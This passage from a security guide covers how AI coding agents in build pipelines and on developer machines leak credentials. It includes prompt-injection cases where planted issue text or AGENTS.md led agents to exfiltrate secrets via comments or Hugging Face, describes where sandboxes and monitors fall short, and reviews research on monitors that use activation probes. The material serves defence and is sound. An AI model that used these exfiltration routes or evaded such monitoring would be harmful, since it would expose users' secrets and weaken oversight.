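- After another patch, Meged used Claude Code's web fetcher to send data through the public download counters of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

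The last flaw, CVE-2026-54316, existed because Claude Code approved every page on `huggingface.co` in advance, including pages an attacker controlled. A workflow's list of allowed tools didn't restrict these requests. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and lists versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected, so pipelines should run a later version.

Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read them from the parent process, as they could in Copilot. According to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, the tool also trusted the project folder automatically when it ran unattended, and loaded configuration and environment variables from it. In a pipeline, that folder may contain an outsider's files, and no developer has accepted a prompt that would justify trusting them. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum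 severity, in its advisory of 24 April, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces. Google has changed how unattended runs decide which folders to trust. The change may break existing workflows, so a team should test the update instead of postponing it.

SC Media reports that the weak point in Codex was a workflow for finding duplicate issues, which ran the agent twice in the same folder. An outsider could get the first run to write instructions into `AGENTS.md`, and the second run, which had more permissions, loaded them as trusted guidance. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented the file as an untrusted input. This fixed OpenAI's repository, but Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports the researchers' warning that other organisations' workflows with several agent runs may still be vulnerable.

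Vendors have patched all the flaws Meged reported. Meged advises reading a product's defaults rather than its documentation, looking up every action the product labels "safe", "read-only" or "pre-approved", and checking what later steps do with it.

### Secrets that leave as comments

A network allowlist helps little in build pipelines because the job has to reach GitHub, where an outsider can collect the secret. In one case, Copilot's firewall allowed `github.com`, and the agent put the credentials in a file and added it to a pull request, which is how it normally delivers work. GitHub's secret scanner checked the change, but it looked for known key formats and missed the credentials.

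Cutting off the agent's own network access may not prevent a leak either. In the attack on Claude Code Security Review, the agent included the keys in its list of security findings. The program that runs the agent then posted the findings as a comment, as it does after every review. The keys also appeared in the job's log, where a maintainer is less likely to notice them.

A firewall around the whole runner still blocks simpler thefts that send secrets to an unknown server. It would also have blocked the Hugging Face route if that site had not been on its allowlist. But anyone can read a comment on a public project, so the team has to keep secrets away from whatever writes the comment.

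### Splitting the job

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two": a workflow with an agent should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that answers strangers' issues always reads untrusted input, and its answer has to be published. Splitting the work into two jobs, one that runs the agent and one that publishes its answer, keeps the publishing credentials away from the agent.

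1. Decide who may start the agent.
2. Run the agent in a reading job that has no write access and gives the agent no secrets.
3. Pass the agent's answer to a separate publishing job, which contains no model.
4. Have the publishing job check the answer before using it.
5. Give each job's token only the rights that the job needs.

For the first step, a team should allow only people with write access to start the agent, unless it is meant to serve strangers. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own example workflow set `allowed_non_write_users` to `"*"`, which let any GitHub user start the agent. Teams that copied an example should check for that line. Limiting who can start the agent doesn't make the text it reads safe, as the Copilot case showed. An attacker may also be able to edit an issue after the workflow starts, so the job should use the text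 recorded in the event instead of fetching the issue again.

The reading job usually needs one secret, the model's API key. The proxy described in the previous section can keep that key outside the agent's container. Microsoft advises a separate key for each workflow and environment, and a low spending limit reduces the loss if a key leaks anyway. The agent should have only the tools its task requires. For example, an agent that only sorts issues doesn't need a shell. Standing instructions to treat issue text as data, not commands, may stop crude attacks, but the split between jobs has to protect credentials even when the agent ignores those instructions.

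The workflow's `permissions` settings can narrow the token's access. The `id-token: write` permission needs particular care because it lets a job request an identity token and exchange it for access to another service. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* describes an attack in which that exchange led to write access to the repository. A short token lifetime offers little protection against this or other automated thefts.

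The two jobs also must not share a writable folder or cache. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) traces a path from instructions injected into an issue, through Codex's labelling workflow and a shared cache, towards the published Codex package.

### One pipeline before and after

Suppose a public project uses an agent to label new issues as bugs, questions or documentation requests. The original workflow does this in a single job, with a repository token that can write to code and issues. The job also holds the model key and an npm token, because someone set the npm token for the whole workflow file so that a release job could use it. The agent has a shell and applies the label itself.

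The new version looks like this:

```yaml
name: Label new issues
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions: {}

jobs:
  read:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 10
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.agent.outputs.label }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - id: agent
        run: ./tools/label-issue
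        env:
          MODEL_KEY: ${{ secrets.TRIAGE_MODEL_KEY }}
          TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
          BODY: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}

  publish:
    needs: read
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|question|documentation)
              gh issue edit "$NUMBER" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
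            *)
              echo "Refused a label that is not on the list"
              exit 1 ;;
          esac
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          NUMBER: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          LABEL: ${{ needs.read.outputs.label }}
```

`label-issue` stands for a script that the team writes. It starts a proxy that holds the model key, runs the agent in a container that can contact only that proxy, and saves the label the agent chooses as the job's output. The container gets the issue's text but not the key or access to the runner's other processes. The `persist-credentials` line stops the download step from leaving the repository token on disk, where later steps could read it.

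| Step | Old workflow: secrets the agent can reach | New workflow: secrets in the job | New workflow: secrets the agent can reach |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Download the code | None yet; the agent hasn't started | Read-only repository token | None; the agent hasn't started |
| Read the issue and choose a label | Repository token with write access, model key, npm token | Read-only repository token, model key with a low limit | None |
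| Check the label | No such step | Token that can write to issues | None; no agent in this job |
| Apply the label | Repository token with write access, model key, npm token | Token that can write to issues | None; no agent in this job |

The npm token moves to a separate release workflow that only maintainers can start. Before this change, a planted instruction could have exposed the token and let an outsider publish a malicious version of the package. Now the same instruction can at worst make the agent choose the wrong label from a list of three. If the agent escaped its container, it might obtain a model key with a low limit and a token that reads public code. The new setup requires a second runner and a script that the team has to maintain.

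The publishing job receives the label as an environment variable and compares it with a fixed list of words. Pasting the agent's output into the shell code would let an attacker run commands in the job that has write access. The attackers in the September campaign against 61 repositories looked for that mistake in workflows that handled issue text.

### Replies and code changes

A list of permitted answers works for labels but not for written replies. If the agent has no access to secrets, its reply can't reveal any, though it may still contain a malicious link or bad advice. The publishing job can limit the reply's length and remove links and images, or hold the reply until a maintainer approves it.

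The reply can also contain anything else the agent was able to read. Levi's *GitLost* describes how Noma Security used an issue in a public repository to make GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents in pipelines, reveal data from the same organisation's private repositories. Read-only access didn't prevent this, because the agent only had to read the data and post a public reply. An agent that answers the public should therefore be able to read only the public repository.

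If the agent proposes code, the reading job can output a patch, a file that lists the changes. The publishing job opens a pull request from the patch without running its code. It should reject patches that alter workflow files or agent instructions such as `AGENTS.md`, since those could change what a later job does. A separate job without secrets should test the proposed code, and a maintainer should read the change before merging it.

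## Testing the protection and responding to a leak

A settings file can look correct and still leave a credential exposed, on a laptop or a build server. To check, a team can plant fake credentials, openly ask the agent to read them, and then ask it to contact a server the team owns.

### A test with fake credentials

Each fake should be a different string, such as `fake-home-4821`, so that the tester can tell where a value came from and search for it later. A plain string works better than an imitation key because Codex might hide the key, making a successful read look like a failed one. Vaughan's *Credential Exfiltration Defence in Depth* reports that Codex has hidden secrets in the commands it displays since version 0.147.0.

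1. Copy the project and its agent settings to a new folder, leaving out any real secrets.
2. Put one fake in a new file in a home-folder location that the rules cover, such as `~/.aws/leak-test`, and another in the copy's `.env.local` file.
3. In a terminal, set a variable that the rules cover, such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`, to the third fake. Start the agent from that terminal in its usual mode.
4. Ask the agent to read each fake with a shell command, then with its built-in file tool, then through an MCP server that can read files. Explain that the values are fake.
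5. Ask it to load a page from the test server with a shell command, the built-in web fetcher and an MCP server, using a different page name each time and sending no secret. The server's log shows which requests arrived.
6. Repeat the test with an ordinary project file, a harmless variable and an allowed host. If these fail too, the tool may simply be broken.
7. Delete the fakes and any permissions saved during the test.

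The grid shows the expected results for Claude Code with the earlier file settings, a `deny` entry for the variable and a strict allowlist.

| | Shell command | Built-in tool | Local MCP server |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fake in the home folder | Blocked | Blocked by the `Read` rule | Reads it |
| Fake in the project | Blocked | Blocked by the `Read` rule | Reads it |
| Fake in a variable | Missing | Refused on Linux; no such route on macOS | Has it, unless scrubbing is on |
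| Unlisted host | Refused | Refused only if a permission rule denies it | Connects |

The last column shows a failure even when every setting is correct, because local MCP servers run outside Claude Code's sandbox. In Codex, the first two columns should show the same results for the fake files.

| Failure | Likely cause | What to do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Shell commands read both files and reach the server | The sandbox isn't running | Install what is missing, restart the agent and repeat the test |
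| A shell command reads one of the files | A rule names the wrong folder, or another settings file reopens it | Check the combined settings, which Claude Code lists in the Config tab of `/sandbox` |
| The file tool reads a file that the shell couldn't | No `Read` rule covers it | Add one |
| A shell command finds the variable | The rules omit its name, or a shell startup file set it again | Correct the rule and remove the secret from the startup file |
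| Only the web fetcher reaches the server | The allowlist doesn't apply to the fetcher | Restrict the fetcher with a permission rule |
| The MCP server succeeds | It runs outside the sandbox | Run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, or remove the server |

#### Misleading results

Anthropic says that commands the user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test the limits on Claude's own commands. The tester has to ask Claude to run the command instead. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a `codex sandbox` command that runs any command the user gives it inside the sandbox, so the user can test the sandbox without the model.

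A missing dependency can also leave the sandbox off. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two packages, bubblewrap and socat. Claude Code looks for them only at startup, so the user has to restart it after installing them. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a system policy can prevent bubblewrap from working even when it is installed. To check whether the sandbox is on, the user can ask Claude to create an empty file in the home folder with a shell command. If the command succeeds even though the settings don't allow writing there, it ran without the sandbox.

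Claude may offer to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the tester should decline. If a permission rule allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt, so a successful read may have happened outside the sandbox.

If the model refuses to try, the tester should mark that cell as untested. A real block produces an error from the operating system, the proxy or a permission rule.

The network test needs a server with a public address, because both products have separate rules for local addresses. `ping` can't test the allowlist, because Claude Code's sandbox blocks its traffic whatever the allowlist contains. If the proxy refuses a web request, the program receives a 403 error. A "network is unreachable" error usually means that the program didn't use the proxy, so the allowlist wasn't tested. In auto mode without a strict allowlist, the classifier may approve the connection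 because the user asked for it.

A team should repeat the test after it updates the agent, changes the settings or adds an MCP server. The grid covers only an unlisted host, so approved services that accept uploads need their own test.

### What detection can see

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Proxy log | Which hosts the agent contacted or tried to contact | The contents of encrypted requests; traffic that bypasses the proxy |
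| Agent telemetry | Tool calls, approvals and, if enabled, full commands | Programs that run outside the agent |
| Endpoint security software | Processes, file changes and connections on the machine | The reason for an action; activity inside a virtual machine |
| Honeytoken | An attempt to use a stolen fake credential | A thief who never tries it |
| Provider log | Use of a real credential | A stolen copy that nobody has used yet |

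#### Agent telemetry

Claude Code and Codex can send telemetry, a stream of records, to a log server the team chooses, but neither does so by default.

Even after a team turns it on, Claude Code leaves out commands and tool arguments unless `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is set, according to Anthropic. With that setting, the records include the full text of each shell command and whether Claude asked to run it outside the sandbox. They also name the MCP server and tool behind each call, where the default records may contain only the placeholder `mcp_tool`. This example for an organisation's managed settings sends the detailed records to a server at `logs.example.com`:

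```json
{
  "env": {
    "CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY": "1",
    "OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER": "otlp",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_PROTOCOL": "http/protobuf",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT": "https://logs.example.com",
    "OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS": "1"
  }
}
```

Managed settings are the right place to configure the log export, because a downloaded project can otherwise turn it off. Claude Code ignores settings in project files that would redirect the records to the project author's server. To check the configuration, an administrator can submit a prompt and look for a `claude_code.user_prompt` record on the log server.

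Claude Code sends only raw records, so the team has to write its own alerts. Useful ones include alerts for commands that run outside the sandbox and for file tools that open a credential path. The detailed records may contain passwords from commands, and Codex's records include snippets of tool output, so the log server needs as much protection as the credentials.

OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team combines these records with endpoint security software, which watches the processes and files on a computer. An endpoint alert shows that Codex did something unusual but not why. To find out why, an AI triage agent examines the user's request, the tool calls, the approvals and the proxy's decisions, and people review its analysis. This helps the team distinguish a theft from a developer's odd but legitimate request.

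#### Leaks that look like normal traffic

Suppose an agent that is allowed to use GitHub posts a token in a comment there. The proxy log records a connection to an approved host, and GitHub's log records an authorised user posting a comment. Both entries are routine, so only someone who compares the comment with the agent's task would see that anything is wrong.

The provider's log may not help if the attacker supplies the account. In the Cowork case, the upload used the attacker's key, so searching the victim's account would probably have found nothing.

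#### What a virtual machine hides

If an agent works in a virtual machine, endpoint software on the host computer can detect only the program that runs the virtual machine, not the commands inside it. Corporate security teams raised this objection when they evaluated Anthropic's Cowork. Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs, but it acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring, since administrators get the logs after the fact.

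Isolation is still worthwhile because it prevents thefts that endpoint software might only report. To regain some visibility, a team can log connections at a proxy outside the virtual machine and send the agent's telemetry to a separate server while the agent works.

When an agent runs directly on the computer, endpoint software can monitor the agent's own files. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) presents a toolkit from the security company SpecterOps that lists where Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI store logins and conversations, and includes ready-made queries for monitoring those locations. An alert when an unfamiliar program opens one of these files could catch malware that collects agents' logins, but it would be less useful against the agent itself, which opens them constantly.

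#### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential that raises an alarm when someone reads or uses it. Most raise the alarm only when used, because they are valid logins to an account with no rights, and the provider reports any attempt to log in. GitGuardian points out that honeytokens don't prevent a machine from being compromised.

Decoy credentials can give a very fast warning. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers that offered fake AWS credentials in `.env` files. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets and within ten seconds tried to use them to run an AI model on Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon refused all nineteen requests because the account behind the fakes was set to deny everything. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels also tried a stolen fake after ten seconds.

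These thieves were automated web scanners. Someone who steals through a coding agent may take longer to try the fake credential, or never try it. But the scanners also looked for the configuration files of the coding tools Claude, Cursor and Aider, so some thieves already know where coding agents store keys.

A team should plant a different honeytoken in each location, so that an alarm shows which file or variable leaked. It is useful to plant one in a folder that the sandbox blocks, because an alarm from there also means that the block failed or that something outside the sandbox read the file. The team should trigger each honeytoken once to check that the alarm reaches someone. Codex has no built-in honeytokens, but a team can add a fake key to the `set` line of Codex's environment policy, which would pass it to every command.

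### Detecting theft inside the model

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) built three detectors to test whether software could detect credential theft while a model was processing a request. They tried the detectors on small open models, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B.

The first detector is an activation probe, which examines the numbers the model computes internally after reading the secrets and the request, but before writing any output. The probe compares these numbers with a baseline from 500 harmless prompts, and a small classifier predicts whether the model is about to use a credential improperly. On Qwen 7B, the probe wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. Its AUROC was 0.998, meaning a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. A simple search of the output for the secret had an AUROC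 of 0.73, partly because a model can encode a secret before writing it.

The second detector looks for honeytokens in the model's output. In a small set of scenarios, it caught 99% of leaks of a single fake. If a thief picks one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* fakes, the chance of detection is:

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − miss rate)

With five real credentials, five fakes and a 1% miss rate, the formula gives 49.5%. Fifteen fakes would raise that to about 74%. The formula no longer holds if the attacker can tell which credentials are real, for example from a label next to the production database key.

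The third detector keeps a running total of how much each reply seems to reveal, to catch an attacker who extracts a secret a few characters at a time. The researchers wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns, each containing four to eight small leaks. The detector caught 45 of the 50 conversations (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%), on average at the ninth turn, with no false blocks. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, caught 12%.

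This detector can't stop a sudden leak because it needs at least three turns to act. It blocks when its running total reaches 10 bits, and each turn can add at most 4.09. In the conversations it missed, the leak happened early and the conversation ended before the total reached the limit.

In a separate test with single requests, the combined system did better than the version that works without access to the model's internals:

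| System | Attacks detected | False alarms |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| All detectors | 94% | 1.8% |
| Version without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Honeytokens with an input filter | 82% | 15% |

The false-alarm rates were measured on 1,000 harmless prompts. Even a rate of 1.8% would be a burden in daily use. If a company's agents made 10,000 requests a day and one was an attack, the combined system would raise about 180 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 190 would be real.

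Two limits keep this system from protecting most coding agents today. Customers of hosted models such as Claude can't see the internal numbers that the probe needs. Coding agents usually send secrets out through tool calls, and the detectors don't examine the arguments of those calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and suggest applying the honeytoken and running-total checks to tool calls before they run.

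### Responding to a leak

If a leak looks possible, the order of the response matters because a thief may use a credential within seconds.

1. Stop the session.
2. List every credential the agent could reach.
3. Revoke them before investigating further.
4. Check each provider's records for signs of use.
5. Look for copies in logs, commits and transcripts.

#### Stopping the session and listing credentials

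Closing the terminal may not stop the agent, because Claude Code can run background sessions in separate processes. The developer should end those sessions too and disconnect the machine from the network. On a build server, the team should cancel the running job.

The machine should stay on until someone has copied the evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps some working files in the system's temporary folder, which a restart may clear. It also deletes old transcripts, after 30 days by default, so the team should copy those too.

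The list should include everything the agent could have read, even if the transcript shows only one file, because a program the agent ran may have opened others without displaying their contents. The results of the fake-credential test and the inventory of credential files are good starting points. The list should also include the agent's own login. Kramer notes that this login may include a refresh token, which someone can use to get a new access token after the current one expires.

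#### Revoking first

GitHub advises treating a suspected incident as real if the team can't quickly rule it out, and containing it before investigating in depth. Revoking a credential means making it stop working, so creating a replacement isn't enough if the old one remains valid.

Revoking a leaked GitHub token can be very quick, because anyone who has the token can revoke it through a public service without logging in (GitHub, 2025). One request can revoke up to 1,000 tokens, and GitHub emails the owner of each.

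GitGuardian recommends finding out what the secret gives access to, checking the logs and learning what will break before replacing it. This makes sense for a password that a live service depends on, because revoking it could cause an outage. But revoking most credentials on a developer's machine affects only that developer, who can log in again, so the team should revoke those immediately. For a production password, the team can limit which addresses may connect, create a second login, switch the service to it and disable the old one before examining the logs.

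Separate credentials for agents make this decision easier. For example, revoking a Cowork session's token doesn't affect the user's login.

#### Checking use and finding copies

A thief may have used the stolen credential to create another way in, which will still work after the team revokes the original. On GitHub, the team should search the audit log for actions by the stolen token and look for unfamiliar deploy keys (which give access to a repository), webhooks, workflow files and authorised apps. Even if the log shows no such actions, someone may have used the credential in a way the provider doesn't record.

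Searching for copies is safer after revocation, because the value no longer opens anything if the search itself creates another copy.

| Where to look | What to search |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects`, `history.jsonl`, shell snapshots, the temporary folder and any heap snapshots |
| Codex | `~/.codex/sessions`, `archived_sessions` and `history.jsonl` |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/chats`, where conversations are in databases that may need a special tool to read |
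| Project | Current files, commit history and agent settings |
| Elsewhere | Build logs, telemetry servers and backups |

Once the team has saved its evidence, `claude purge` can delete a project's transcripts. It does not delete the shell snapshots, the session's temporary files or heap snapshots. A heap snapshot is a copy of the program's memory that a user can create for troubleshooting, and it can contain the whole conversation and any credentials the program held.

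#### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer's agent reads a hostile web page and sends out a file that contains a GitHub token, an AWS key and a honeytoken. The first two delays below match those in the Copilot test and the decoy-server study.

| Time | Event |
| :- | :- |
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the page |
| 10:00:28 | The file reaches the attacker |
| 10:00:38 | The attacker's script tries the honeytoken and sets off the alarm |
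| 10:01 | The script uses the GitHub token to add a deploy key to a repository |
| 10:03 | The developer stops the agent and disconnects the machine |
| 10:07 | A colleague finishes the list: the two stolen credentials, an npm token and the agent's login |
| 10:12 | The colleague has revoked all four from another computer |
| 10:30 | The audit log reveals the deploy key, and the colleague removes it |
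| 11:30 | The team finds the AWS key in a transcript and on the telemetry server, but not in any commit |

The attacker had working copies of the stolen credentials for less than 12 minutes. If the team had finished its search before revoking them, the attacker could have used them for about an hour and a half. The deploy key stayed in place until 10:30 because revoking the token didn't remove it.

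The team shouldn't restart the agent in the same project until they have found how the instruction got in. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in CLAUDE.md, the agent's saved memory or a shared folder can load again in every new session. After removing the instruction and correcting the setting that exposed the file, the team should repeat the test with fake credentials before putting new real ones on the machine.
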